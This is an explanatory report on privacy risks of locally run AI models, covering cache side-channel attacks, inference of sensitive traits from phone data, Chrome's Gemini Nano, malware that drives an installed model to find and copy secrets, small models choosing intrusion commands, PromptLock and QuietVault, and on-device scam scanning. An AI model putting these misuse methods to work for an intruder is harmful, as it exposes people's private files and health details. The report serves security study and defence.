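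In the laboratory tests, the attack recovered the meaning of 57% to 87% of full answers to general questions, depending on the computer, software and model. For the first 32 tokens of an answer, the range was 26% to 62%. When OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, ran live with a local model, the attack recovered the meaning of 30% of the openings of its answers, compared with 62% in the comparable laboratory test.

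Even 30% may be too high, because Weiss and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the meaning was the same. In one case that model counted as a success, the original compared fibromyalgia with chronic fatigue syndrome, but the reconstruction compared cyanobacteria with fungi. An eavesdropper interested in the user's health would have learned little from it. Other reconstructions were exact, including one about exercise, anxiety and depression.

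The attack also needs a good deal of preparation:

- The spying program has to run on the same processor core as the model's software. This requires a feature called simultaneous multithreading, which many computers have on by default.
- It must first send its own prompts to the local server to learn how the cache responds. This took 250 unusual prompts over about six minutes, or 7,650 ordinary ones over about three hours.
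- The attacker then has to train the model that reconstructs the text, which took up to six hours for openings and up to four more days for full answers.
- Restarting the server makes the preparation useless, because the table moves to a different place in memory.

An assistant that runs for weeks is therefore a much better target than a program that someone opens for ten minutes. Turning off multithreading would block the attack, but Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25% to 35%.

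Their method recovers only the model's answers. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack that can also expose the user's prompts. According to Weiss and colleagues, that attack works only if the spying program shares the model's data in memory and the main processor handles an early step of the computation. It fails when the whole model runs on a graphics card, as is common.

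A malicious program running under the owner's account could usually open LM Studio's saved chats, which would be far easier than either side-channel attack. These attacks matter more when the operating system blocks the program from reading those files, or when the user's software doesn't save chats.

### Can these faults be fixed?

Most of these faults can be fixed. LM Studio could ship with its prompt log turned off. The llama.cpp server could check who owns a saved conversation before restoring it. Ollama could require a password for connections from other computers. Unless the server is exposed, an attacker also needs a program on the victim's machine, an account on the same server, or possession of the machine. A cloud provider needs none of these, because users send it every prompt as part of using the service.

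The comparison should also include the provider's software. A cloud server has to unpack requests, fill in templates and hold text in memory, and its users can't clear that memory by quitting a program. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only local software, so their results don't show that it handles prompts worse than a provider's software does.

This reply is strongest for one person whose laptop has an encrypted disk, up-to-date software and a server that accepts only local connections. The summary of the clinic messages may still be in a chat history, but the owner can find and delete the files, and no company has a copy. Default settings still matter a great deal because few people will look for a setting called `logSensitiveData`.

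Whoever runs a shared server takes the provider's place, often without a security team or a privacy policy. Murtuza notes that Ollama's detailed logging may record the full text of prompts and answers. If three housemates share a server, the one who manages it could turn on this logging and read what the other two ask.

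## What apps can infer from a phone's photos, calendar and contacts

People who run their own model choose what to give it, but phone apps often get personal data because the owner once tapped "Allow" and forgot about it. Android and iPhones isolate apps from one another and require the owner's permission before an app can read photos, calendars, contacts or location. These permissions control what an app can read, but not what it can infer from the data.

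Suppose a phone's owner has messages from a clinic and lets a shopping app read the calendar and contacts, but not the messages. If the contacts include an oncology ward and the calendar has an appointment there every third Tuesday, a language model could easily guess that someone is having chemotherapy.

Profiling people from their phones predates language models. *Preferences Prediction using a Gallery of Mobile Device based on Scene Recognition* (2019) describes a system that grouped the faces in a photo gallery, took the most frequent face to be the owner's, and estimated that person's age, gender and ethnicity. It analysed private photos on the phone and sent only the others to a server. Its developers had to decide in advance what it would look for, whereas a language model can take a request in ordinary words and combine information from photos and a calendar.

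### The Priva-See study

Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, tested this on real phones. They built an app called Priva-See and paid 465 adults in the United States $15 each to use it. The study worked like this:

1. The app collected up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, up to 5,000 contacts, the phone's current location and ten photos. It chose photos that were likely to be revealing, favouring screenshots and albums with names like "private" or "secret".
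2. It uploaded the data to a university computing cluster. There, an open-weight Llama model with 70 billion parameters read the text and location data, and a 90-billion-parameter one examined the photos.
3. The researchers' prompts asked for guesses about sensitive subjects such as health, politics and relationships. A further step kept the five guesses that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate.
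4. The participant rated each guess for accuracy and comfort, then saw the model's stated reasons for it.

Priva-See's models ran on servers, so the study measures what a capable model can learn from this data but doesn't test the effect of running the model on the phone. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model would need 35 GB of memory, far more than a phone has.

Participants rated 48.8% of the guesses as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate and 30.9% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate. Medical conditions came up in 8.5% of the guesses, religion in 4.5%, mental health in 2.6% and politics in 2.4%. These shares partly reflect the prompts, which asked for sensitive subjects.

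Some of the guesses needed very little reasoning. One participant's calendar entry read "Happy 2 Months on Concerta", and the model concluded that the participant had ADHD. Another calendar listed an ultrasound under someone's name, and the participant confirmed that a sister-in-law, who hadn't installed anything, was pregnant. Relatives or relationships featured in 9.6% of the guesses, and 23.9% were about the participant "or someone close to them".

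Plain text was surprisingly useful to the models. When a model's reasons for a guess mentioned the calendar or reminders, participants rated the guess as accurate 59.3% of the time. The reasons mentioned photos least often, at 15.1%, though the models were given only ten photos per person.

Radway and colleagues also asked participants, before and after the demonstration, how comfortable they would be letting a social media app read each type of data. Comfort fell for all four types. In their statistical model, the odds that a typical participant would give a higher comfort rating fell by about two-thirds for photos and by 40% for contacts, which people were already reluctant to share. Afterwards, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they would not. Thirteen people became more willing to share. Participants stated these intentions right after an unsettling demonstration,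 and Radway and colleagues acknowledge that some may have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers.

### How far to trust the accuracy figures

Only the participants judged whether the model's guesses were accurate. They know their own lives best, but they might deny an embarrassing truth or accept a flattering mistake. One person whose income the model had overestimated wrote, "I would like to have high income and have people think that." Participants were also more comfortable with guesses they rated as accurate. This could mean that people don't mind software being right about them, or that they tend to rate guesses they like as accurate.

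Vague statements are a bigger problem because they fit nearly everyone. "You or someone close to you has a medical condition," for example, would be true of most families. Radway and colleagues did not measure how much this affected their results. They could have done so by also showing participants guesses made about other people. If participants had rated 30% of those as accurate, the 48.8% would look much less impressive.

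Some guesses included a therapist's name or an insurance policy number, so vagueness can't explain all the results. In those cases, though, the model was mostly copying from a calendar or a photo. Copying a policy number into a profile still harms privacy, but it is weak evidence of how well models deduce things that nobody wrote down.

The sample also affects the figures. About half of the eligible people the researchers invited did not accept, and those with the most to hide may well have been among them. It is somewhat reassuring that the participants scored about as high on a standard measure of privacy concern as people in earlier studies. They were also poorer than the general population, with 28.7% earning under $25,000 a year compared with 8.2% nationally. This probably lowered the accuracy somewhat, because the models often estimated that people earned as much as their neighbours.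 Wrong income estimates made up a third of the errors participants described.

Radway and colleagues compare their results with those of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. They cite a 2019 finding by Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield that major brokers were right 24.4% of the time, on average, about people's gender and age group. That makes Priva-See look twice as accurate, but the tasks were very different:

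- The brokers had to answer a set question, while Priva-See could choose its five most promising guesses on any subject and leave out the rest.
- A broker that puts a 36-year-old in the 25–34 group is simply wrong. Priva-See could get credit for a statement that fits half the country.
- Priva-See's ratings came from participants who had just handed over their calendars and contacts, which a broker may never have seen.

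A fair test would use both methods to infer the age group and gender of the same people. Until someone runs that test, the comparison shows little about which is better.

The researchers call their accuracy figures a lower bound because an advertising company would have more data and computing power. A company could learn more about each person from 5,000 photos than from ten. It wouldn't necessarily be right more often, though, because it might want the same facts about every customer, including those whose phones contain no good clues.

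### If the model ran inside the app

An app could do the same work with a model on the phone. Apple and Google both let apps use the models built into their phones, so the app wouldn't need to include its own. *As We May Search* notes that the small models used to search text by meaning need less than 200 MB of memory. An app could use one to pick out the most revealing calendar entries first.

This would benefit the phone's owner because the app's developer would receive no photos, so none could leak from the developer or be seen by its staff. The developer also wouldn't receive a picture of the owner's daughter just because she was standing next to a horse.

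The developer could still receive the conclusions, which are what an advertiser wants. Ten compressed photos of 300 KB each take up 3 MB, while five sentences of 150 characters each take up 750 bytes, or 1/4,000 as much. An app could easily hide those sentences among its ordinary usage reports.

Local processing could also let the app analyze more photos. Priva-See took only ten per person, partly because uploading them takes time and the researchers had few processors. A model on the phone wouldn't need to upload anything. If it needed ten seconds per photo, it could process 3,000 in a little over eight hours. Phones limit what apps do in the background, so this might take many nights, and the owner might notice the heat or the battery use.

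Some very popular apps already use models on the phone to analyse people, though these are simpler image-recognition models. In *Impressively Scary*, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered the Android versions of TikTok and Instagram. Whenever TikTok's camera was open, a model estimated the age and gender of the person in view, even if no filter was on. Instagram's model scored each photo that someone selected for a video post against more than 500 concepts, even if the person never posted it. TikTok wrote its results to an encrypted file. West and colleagues couldn't determine whether either app's results left the phone or what the companies used them for, and couldn't confidently match either model to the company's privacy policy.

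They also showed the models to 21 social media users. Of the 11 who discussed local processing, five said it would change how they felt and six said it wouldn't. One of those six said that without proof of where the data went, "I just assume the worst."

### How well small models can profile people

Nobody seems to have repeated the Priva-See study with a model small enough for a phone. *Position* (2025) found that only 5.8% of published work on language models and privacy covers this sort of indirect inference. A few recent tests on invented people and labelled photos give some idea of what to expect.

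Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, asked models to guess personal details such as age, occupation and location from invented online comments. GPT-4o, a cloud model from 2024, was right 71.2% of the time, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was right 57.1% of the time. The paper's results also imply accuracies of 54.1% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 33.1% for one with 1 billion. The 3-billion-parameter model is about the size of Apple's phone model and was right about three-quarters as often as GPT-4o. Newer small models probably do better.

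A model's size doesn't reliably predict this ability. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, found that larger models usually guessed better than smaller ones from the same family, but that Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 beat the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. That last result needs caution because they also used Gemma 4 to grade the free-text answers, including its own. They ran every model without the rounding that makes models fit on phones, and that rounding might lower the scores.

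For images, the gap between small and large models depends on the task. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could link scattered clues about 40 fictional people, such as a face in one picture and a document in another, to the right person. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.871 out of 1, and one with 32 billion scored 0.874. The smaller model was somewhat worse at recognising and reading private details in the pictures, scoring 0.345 against 0.380. Real galleries are messier, with blurred pictures and missing links, so the two models' linking scores may not be as close there.

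Sun and colleagues also found that GPT-5 refused about 45% of the linking tasks, although it was right 91% of the time when it answered. The Qwen models hardly ever refused, so a developer who puts an open-weight model inside an app may meet fewer refusals than one who uses a cloud model.

Small models also raise many false alarms. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) tested three models with 4 to 11 billion parameters on photos that people had labelled for private attributes. The models rarely missed an attribute that was present but often reported ones that weren't in the labels, though the labellers may have overlooked some.

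Suppose 20 of an app's 1,000 users are pregnant, and the model identifies 18 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others, which is 49 people. The share of flagged users who are really pregnant is:

18 ÷ (18 + 49) = 27%

An advertiser might find that list very useful, because only 2% of all users are pregnant. The 49 others get a false entry in a profile that they may never see. A smaller model's mistakes therefore don't protect people much, because a less accurate profile may still be worth selling.

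### What the app stores require

Apple and Google both make developers declare what data their apps collect, and show a summary in their stores. Under a 2024 version of Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store*, developers don't have to disclose data that an app processes only on the device, because it doesn't count as "collected". Google has the same exemption. The exemption doesn't cover conclusions that an app draws from this data and sends off the device, which Apple tells developers to consider separately.

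The table applies these rules to an app that concludes from photos that its user is pregnant.

| What the app does | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads and keeps the photos | Must declare photos | Must declare photos |
| Analyses the photos on the phone and sends nothing | No disclosure | No disclosure |
| Analyses them on the phone, then sends and keeps the conclusion | Must declare sensitive information, but not photos | Must declare the conclusion, probably as health data, but not photos |
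| Sends the conclusion for a single request, and the server discards it at once | No disclosure | Must report it to Google, but users don't see it |
| Passes the conclusion to another app on the phone | Not "collected", because it stays on the device | Must normally declare it as sharing |

Google adds that developers who use data to build an advertising profile can't treat that data as short-lived and must declare it. An honest developer therefore can't avoid declaring a profile just by creating it on the phone. Users might even learn more than usual from the resulting label, since "sensitive information" is a clearer warning than "photos", but they wouldn't learn that the information came from their photos.

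The rules depend heavily on developers' honesty. Google writes that its review is "not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of these declarations, and Apple also makes developers responsible for their own answers. Radway and colleagues note that neither store can check what happens to data on a developer's servers. Local processing makes a false label harder to prove, because investigators can no longer look for uploaded photos. They have to take the app apart instead. West and colleagues did this but couldn't find out where the results went.

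### Would the proposed fixes work for local models?

Radway and colleagues make four recommendations, with both uploaded data and local models in mind. Some suit local processing better than others.

Radway and colleagues would first like permission requests to explain the risks as well as the benefits. Android doesn't require apps to give a reason when they ask for access. Apple does, but developers write the reason themselves and naturally stress the benefits. A request for location could instead warn that the app can probably infer where the owner lives and works. This would work equally well for local models, because the phone asks before the app reads anything. It's less clear that people would pay attention. The participants in the study changed their minds after seeing guesses about themselves, which are much more striking than a general warning. The researchers also suggest letting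 people preview such guesses, ideally on the phone, before they grant access, which is closer to what the study tested.

The second proposal is for the phone to run its own model over new photos and other data and warn the owner about sensitive items, such as a picture of a medical bill, which the owner could then move to a hidden album. This could prevent some accidental sharing, whichever kind of model an app uses. But the phone's own software would be searching for the owner's most private material, so the phone maker would have to protect any list of what it finds.

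The third proposal, a log of each item an app opens, would probably do the most to address local profiling. Apple's privacy report shows when an app has used the photo library, but not which photos it opened. An item-level log would show that a simple game had read 4,000 photos overnight, even if it had uploaded nothing. A backup app would produce a similar log for innocent reasons, so owners would still have to judge whether the access made sense. The log also couldn't show what the app had inferred.

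Finally, Radway and colleagues want the companies that supply models to ban developers from using them to make invasive guesses about people. They found that Apple's rules for its on-device model don't explicitly forbid this. Google's rules prohibit using personal data without legally required consent, but an app like Priva-See already has the owner's permission to read the data. A clearer ban would give the companies grounds to remove an app caught making such guesses. Catching one would be hard because AICore keeps no record of the prompts apps send to Gemini Nano, which protects users from Google but also hides what developers are doing. A developer could also avoid the ban by putting an open-weight model in the app. A model with 3 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would add about 1.5 GB, which is large for an app but not unusual for a game.

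## How malware can use a model already on the computer

An app doesn't need to bring its own model if the computer already has one. Since 2024, Google's Chrome browser has downloaded Gemini Nano, a language model of about 4 GB, to desktop computers powerful enough to run it. Many people first heard of it in spring 2026, when a dispute began over whether Google should have asked before installing it. In November, two security researchers showed that an intruder could also use the model.

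### Whether Google should have asked

In That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff describes a test on a Mac in April 2026. Hanff had set up a new Chrome profile for an automated check of websites, in which a script loaded pages and nobody touched the keyboard or mouse. The next day, Chrome installed the model in the background in 14 minutes and 28 seconds. Hanff took the times from a log of file changes that macOS keeps and Chrome can't edit. Chrome had also measured the computer's graphics memory, according to its own records.

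Hanff argues that this broke European law. The ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device, unless the person has explicitly asked for a service that strictly needs it. Chrome works without the model, so on this argument the exception doesn't apply. Hanff also cites the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires companies to be open about how they use personal data. The directive gives Hanff the stronger case because it covers any stored information, even if Google received nothing personal. Google could answer that the model is part of a browser people chose to install, and that it supports a security feature.

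No regulator or court appears to have ruled on this. The post summaries listed with That Privacy Guy's *GTA 6, player profiling and the law* mention a formal complaint against Anthropic over a different program, but none against Google over the download.

Google replied, according to 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026), that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024, that Chrome removes the model when a computer runs low on resources, and that in February it had begun rolling out a switch to turn the model off. 9to5Google found the switch on a Windows computer but not on a Mac with the same version of Chrome.

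If someone deletes the file by hand, Chrome downloads it again. Turning off "On-device AI" in Chrome's settings removes the model and prevents further downloads, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026). By August, Google's help page said that Chrome needs about 20 GB of free space before it will download the model, though the installed size was still about 4 GB. The setting lets people refuse the model once they know about it, but Hanff objects that Chrome should have asked them first.

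### What the model does and what still goes to Google

Hanff's test shows that Chrome installed a file without asking, but not that Google took any data. Which data leaves the computer depends on the feature.

Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* lists features that may use the local model, including web page summaries, writing help, tab organisation and scam warnings. Websites can also send prompts to the model and pass its answers to their own servers.

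When a page shows signs of a tech support scam, Chrome gives its contents to Gemini Nano, the local model, which extracts signals such as the page's apparent purpose. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) explains that Chrome then sends these signals to Google's Safe Browsing service for a final verdict. Chrome does this only for people who have opted in to a setting called Enhanced Protection.

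Chrome's most visible AI feature, the AI Mode button in the address bar, doesn't use the local model. Hanff points out that it sends whatever people type to Google's servers. Google doesn't hide this, since *Go behind the browser with Chrome's new AI features* describes AI Mode as part of Google Search. But someone who has just learned that Chrome contains a local model could easily assume that a button marked "AI" uses it.

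Chrome 147's settings said that the local models run "without sending your data to Google servers", but Google removed those words in Chrome 148, as heise online's *Chrome* confirmed on one of heise's computers. That Privacy Guy offers three explanations: the statement had been false, it was about to become false, or Google's lawyers didn't want to defend it. Hanff asked Google whether the model had ever sent it user data, but presented no evidence that it had. The old wording was probably just too broad, because scam detection was already sending some of the model's output to Google in 2025 for people with Enhanced Protection.

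### Why an intruder would want the model

Intruders often use tools that are already on a computer, because antivirus programs might recognise software they bring themselves. Security specialists call this living off the land. Until recently, intruders could rarely do this with language models, because most computers didn't have one. Malware that used a model generally had to contact an outside service, which could close the attacker's account, and defenders could watch for the traffic.

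In *Living off the Local Model* (2026), Fleshman of the US Army Cyber Institute and Lucas of Nvidia tested whether Gemini Nano removes these obstacles. They assumed that the intruder could already run software with an ordinary user's permissions, for example after tricking the owner into opening an attachment. They controlled the model from outside the browser, using only software that comes with the operating system or Chrome. Running the model produced no network traffic.

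An intruder with that much access can read the owner's files whether or not Gemini Nano is installed. The model lets the intruder search them by meaning. Suppose the owner has copied the clinic messages to the computer. A search for the name of a disease would miss "your results are back, please ring us", but a model asked to find anything about the owner's health might well pick it out.

Chrome is supposed to download the model for a website only after a person clicks on something. Fleshman and Lucas found that an intruder could bypass this check, and reported the problem to Google on November 10, 2026. Google marked the report "Won't Fix". Chrome's security rules don't cover attacks by software already running as the user, because such software "can do anything you can do".

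Microsoft made much the same argument about theft from Recall. But Recall creates new records that an intruder could steal, whereas Gemini Nano only makes it easier to search data already on the computer.

The problem extends beyond Chrome. Microsoft is adding a local model to its Edge browser and lets apps use another local model on Copilot+ PCs. An earlier demonstration by Oesch and colleagues, which Fleshman and Lucas cite, used a model the victim had installed through Ollama.

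### How well it sorts files and pictures

Fleshman and Lucas tested Gemini Nano on public collections of files, emails and pictures. For most of the tasks they report a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of targets found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding files that contain passwords or keys, among files with convincing decoys | F1 of 0.77 |
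| Finding the same files among ordinary program files | F1 of 0.91 |
| Detecting any personal data in an email | F1 of 0.92 |
| Detecting contact details, financial data or government ID numbers in an email | F1 of 0.74 |
| Sorting pictures into ten categories | 98% correct |
| Choosing and using the right software tool, or none if none fits | 86% correct |

In both password tests, the model found 93% of the files with secrets. Of the files it flagged, 65% actually contained secrets in the test with decoys, compared with 90% in the test with ordinary files.

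The task is harder on a real computer, where hardly any files contain a password. In the main test, half of the 500 files did. If the test with ordinary files had the same balance, a precision of 90% means that the model wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless files. On a computer with 10,000 files, 20 of which contained secrets, it would find about 19 of them and also flag around 1,000 others. Fewer than 2% of the flagged files would be worth stealing. The intruder would still have to read only about a tenth of the files, but might get a similar result from an ordinary program that looks for text shaped like a password. Fleshman and Lucas don't report comparing the model with such a program.

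The emails came from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Another AI model had supplied the labels, so the scores measure agreement between the two models rather than Gemini Nano's accuracy. The 0.92 is also easier to reach than it looks, because a program that flagged every email would score the same if 85% of them contained a name or another personal detail. The 0.74 for more sensitive details is a better guide to what a thief could find.

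The picture test used 250 photographs from a set that its creator describes as easy to classify. Sorting them into categories is much easier than finding a photo of a hospital letter in a large photo collection.

### The simulated operation

Fleshman and Lucas also staged a small attack to test whether the model could combine these abilities. The model had to find a password in a picture, use it to open an encrypted archive, work out which of five files contained a secret key, and copy that file to another folder. The picture was artificial, and the copied file stayed on the computer.

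When the model had only a general goal, it succeeded in 60% of trials. When the researchers gave it a plan and kept track of which steps it had finished, it succeeded in 82% (41 of 50). In two of the nine failures, it copied the wrong file. In the other seven, it had trouble reading the password and ran out of steps.

The plan specified where to find the password and what to do with it. A real intruder would often have to discover both, and the model did badly at that. Fleshman and Lucas conclude that the model plans unreliably but can reliably carry out someone else's plan. "Reliably" is too strong, since the model failed nearly one time in five on a task with five files, but an intruder who can try again may not need anything better.

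Windows' built-in antivirus flagged one version of the program that controlled the model but missed a smaller version. Two versions are too few to show how often antivirus software would catch this kind of attack.

### When the model has to choose its own actions

Two other studies from 2026 gave small models harder tasks. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) looked at remote access trojans, which are programs that let an attacker control someone else's computer from a distance. A person normally decides what such a program does next, and the study tested whether a local model with 8 billion parameters could make those decisions instead.

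The experiment ran the model on the attacker's side of an isolated laboratory network and did not involve building any malware. The target was Metasploitable2, a practice machine deliberately built with many security holes. A separate program scanned the target and ranked the most promising ways in. The model then suggested commands, received the results and tried again if it failed. Each service running on the target counted as one task, and only proven control of the machine counted as success.

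The model completed 6 of 55 tasks (10.9%) over three runs. It succeeded with the same two services every time, and in both cases the scan results pointed to one obvious action. With the others, it invented commands, misread results, or repeated a failed approach in slightly different words.

You et al. acknowledge that the ranking program might have achieved even the two successes without the model, but they didn't test this. The model's training data also probably included published instructions for breaking into Metasploitable2.

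They argue that a success rate of one in ten could still be dangerous because automated attempts cost almost nothing to repeat. But the model failed on the same services in all three runs, so trying again on the same machine would probably achieve little. Trying thousands of machines would work only if some were about as badly protected as Metasploitable2, as those in a small business or school might be.

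In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) studied language models small enough that malware might one day include one. They tested seven models, with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on writing programs that list the folders on a computer and programs that give an intruder a way back in. Malware that writes its own code could look different on every computer, which would make it harder for antivirus software to recognise.

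The best model almost always produced a working program within five attempts. This measure flatters a model. If each attempt were independent and worked only 60% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five would be:

1 − 0.4⁵ = 99%

The near-perfect results also came from prompts that spelled out the task step by step and included examples. How the researchers described the task affected the results more than their other prompting techniques did. An attacker who can describe a program in that much detail could probably write it without the model, so the main benefit of using one would be variety in the code.

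Model size is also still an obstacle. A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up 3 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and a download that large is hard to hide. Hortea and colleagues conclude that even these models are too demanding for widespread use in malware, though they expect this to change. An intruder who finds Gemini Nano already installed doesn't need to download a model.

### PromptLock, QuietVault and real attacks

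In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware locks or steals files so that attackers can demand money. PromptLock contained instructions for a language model, which wrote the attack scripts while the program was running. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking, but it hadn't found any victims.

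PromptLock turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University, who described it in a paper called *Ransomware 3.0*. You et al. also describe it as an academic proof of concept. It is therefore evidence that such a program can work, but not that criminals were using one.

PromptLock used an open-weight model from OpenAI through Ollama, so it didn't depend on a company's chatbot service. The Ollama server could be on the victim's computer, but ESET noted that an attacker could also connect to one somewhere else, so the frequent news reports that the model ran locally were only partly true. The model had 20 billion parameters. *Ransomware 3.0* used the same model and one with 120 billion, and Hortea and colleagues say that both need server-class hardware. A powerful laptop can run the smaller one, but its owner would probably notice.

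QuietVault, by contrast, stole data from real victims. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that the malware took the access keys software developers use for GitHub and NPM, two services for sharing code. It then prompted AI tools it found on the victim's computer to look for more secrets, and uploaded the results to GitHub.

QuietVault lived off the land as Fleshman and Lucas describe, using AI tools already on the computer, except that the models behind those tools usually ran elsewhere. AI tools for developers normally send prompts to a company's servers, where the company can in principle detect and refuse malicious ones.

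A paper by You and colleagues lists other real intrusions that used AI, including PromptSteal, a program used by a state-sponsored group, and an espionage campaign disclosed by Anthropic, in which an AI agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. All relied on large cloud models or outside services. There seems to be no publicly documented attack in which criminals used a model running on the victim's own computer. Such attacks could have gone unnoticed, since running the model produces no network traffic, but security companies routinely analyse malware and would probably recognise a prompt inside it.

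### What a local model adds to ordinary spyware

Spyware worked well long before language models, because attackers could sort through the stolen data later. The table compares what spyware can do without a model with what a model could add.

| | Ordinary spyware | Spyware using a cloud model | Spyware using a model on the victim's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it selects files | By name, type or keyword | By meaning | By meaning, with more mistakes |
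| What leaves the computer | Often large amounts of data | Prompts, then the selected files | The selected files or a short summary |
| Who can cut off the model | Not applicable | The provider | The computer's owner or administrator |
| Load on the computer | Low | Low | High while the model is working |

All three need a way into the computer first, and a local model doesn't provide one.

Selection matters most when the attacker wants something specific from one person, such as evidence of an affair or the name of a journalist's source. A gang that steals passwords from thousands of people has less use for it, because passwords are easy to recognise and the gang can sort them on its own machines.

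Mistakes are a problem for the intruder mainly because they add network traffic. Sending 1,000 wrongly flagged files is more conspicuous than sending 19 correct ones. The intruder could have the model check the flagged files again, but that takes time. On the laptop that Fleshman and Lucas used, Gemini Nano needed about 1.4 seconds per prompt with the graphics processor and 3.7 seconds without it. At one prompt per file, reading 10,000 files would take about 4 hours with the graphics processor or 10 hours without it, and long files would need several prompts. The model also used roughly 3 GB of graphics memory, so the owner might notice a slow computer or a noisy fan.

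Fleshman and Lucas expect the error rate to fall. Google has a strong incentive to make Gemini Nano better at reading and summarising, and intruders who use the model would benefit from each improvement without having to develop it themselves.

### Possible defences

An organisation can block the model on the computers it manages. Fleshman and Lucas examined four Chrome policies, none of which is on by default. They found that two prevent any use of the model, but also disable Chrome's own local AI features and any internal websites that rely on them. The other two block only some of the ways an intruder could reach the model.

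Organisations that keep the model installed can watch for unusual behaviour, such as a script starting Chrome when no one is using it. Fleshman and Lucas suggest several such signs but haven't tested them against records from real workplaces, where legitimate automation might set off many false alarms. You et al. recommend looking for chains of actions, since their model could be detected because it repeated commands that had already failed. A more capable model would presumably repeat failed commands less often.

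Fleshman and Lucas propose that browsers show when something is using the model, as they already do for the camera and microphone. The warning would work best if the operating system displayed it, because malware can hide a browser window. They also suggest reporting to administrators which websites use the model and how often. That would help catch intruders, but it would also give employers another way to monitor their staff.

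Home users can turn off On-device AI in Chrome's settings, and Fleshman and Lucas recommend this for anyone who doesn't need it. They tested the policies for organisations but not this switch. Malware running as the owner might be able to turn the model back on, so the switch probably protects less than a managed policy.

Turning the model off could also make a break-in more likely for some people. Tech support scammers often persuade victims to give them remote control of a computer, which provides the access that all these attacks require. Bawa and colleagues found that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so Google's central blocklists can easily miss it, while a model on the computer can examine the page as soon as it opens. Someone with Enhanced Protection who turns off Gemini Nano would lose that check. People without Enhanced Protection would lose less, because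 they benefit only indirectly, through Google's updated blocklists.

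## Scanning private messages and pictures on the phone

Unlike Chrome's scam detector, which reads web pages that are mostly public, some detectors read private messages and pictures on the phone itself, where end-to-end encryption does not hide them. Security researchers call this client-side scanning when someone other than the phone's owner specifies what the software looks for. The consequences for privacy depend heavily on whether the software warns the owner about a fraud, stops a child from sending a picture, or reports someone to the police.

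### Singapore's scam detector

Scams make up more than half of the crimes in Singapore and have cost victims over 4 billion Singapore dollars since 2019, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026). Scammers often use messaging apps, and neither the police nor the app's maker can read end-to-end encrypted messages. On October 14, 2026, Google DeepMind and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, announced a scam detector that reads the messages on the recipient's phone. GovTech released it on November 4 as a public test version of an Android app, AntiScam Pango.

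The detector uses Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. *Google crea AI anti-truffa che analizza i messaggi sullo smartphone* (Punto Informatico) reports that the developers trained it further on anonymised scam reports and information about how local fraudsters operate, without using citizens' private conversations. *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams* (Siew, 2026) explains that this training should help it recognise people impersonating Singapore's banks, public institutions and well-known figures.

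A message goes through these steps:

1. WhatsApp, Telegram or the SMS app shows a notification, which Pango reads if the owner has allowed it to.
2. A small program checks the message for warning signs. It uses little power, so it can run all the time.
3. If the message looks risky, the Gemma model reads a longer series of messages and looks for manipulation, such as a false identity or an unusual request.
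4. If the model suspects a scam, Pango shows a warning and says which parts of the conversation caused it.

Punto Informatico gives the example of a fake recruiter who chats normally for several days and then asks for a fee to complete the hiring. None of the early messages would look suspicious on its own. Pango doesn't block or delete anything, so the phone's owner decides whether to continue the conversation.

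Pango can't open messaging apps' chat histories. Lianhe Zaobao's *用AI分析手机聊天示警诈骗 政府科技局推新应用Pango* (2026) explains that it reads only the notifications they display, and that it isn't available for iPhones because Apple doesn't let apps read other apps' notifications. This limits what Pango can learn about its user, but Radar Digital's *AntiScam Pango* (2026) notes that it may also miss messages that produce no notification. Messaging apps usually don't show one for a chat that is open, so Pango could miss messages that arrive while the victim is replying. It also mainly recognises scams written in English.

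### What Pango keeps and sends

DeepMind's summary of *On-Device AI Against Scams*, by Geewax and de Andrés (2026), describes "zero cloud data egress", meaning that no data goes to the cloud. This applies to the scanning, but Pango's *Does anything ever leave my phone?* describes two ways the app can send data. If the user reports a message, the app shows the user what it will submit, then sends the message and the sender's number or username for review. The user can also turn on analytics, which send combined information about the scam patterns the app finds, but not the messages. GovTech uses this information to refine the model.

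Analytics are off by default, but another help page, Pango's *Can anyone else see my private messages?*, says that a submitted report is the only information that leaves the phone, which is wrong for anyone who has turned analytics on. Radar Digital adds that the app may transmit technical data it needs to work. None of this amounts to sending private chats to the government, but a government app that reads private messages should describe its data flows consistently.

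Users can partly check Pango's main promise by blocking the app's network access, if their phone allows it. Scanning needs no internet connection, so Pango should still issue warnings.

To connect messages sent over several days, Pango presumably has to store the earlier ones, or notes about them, on the phone. As with Recall, a disappearing message might then remain on the phone after the messaging app deletes it, though Pango reads only three apps rather than the whole screen.

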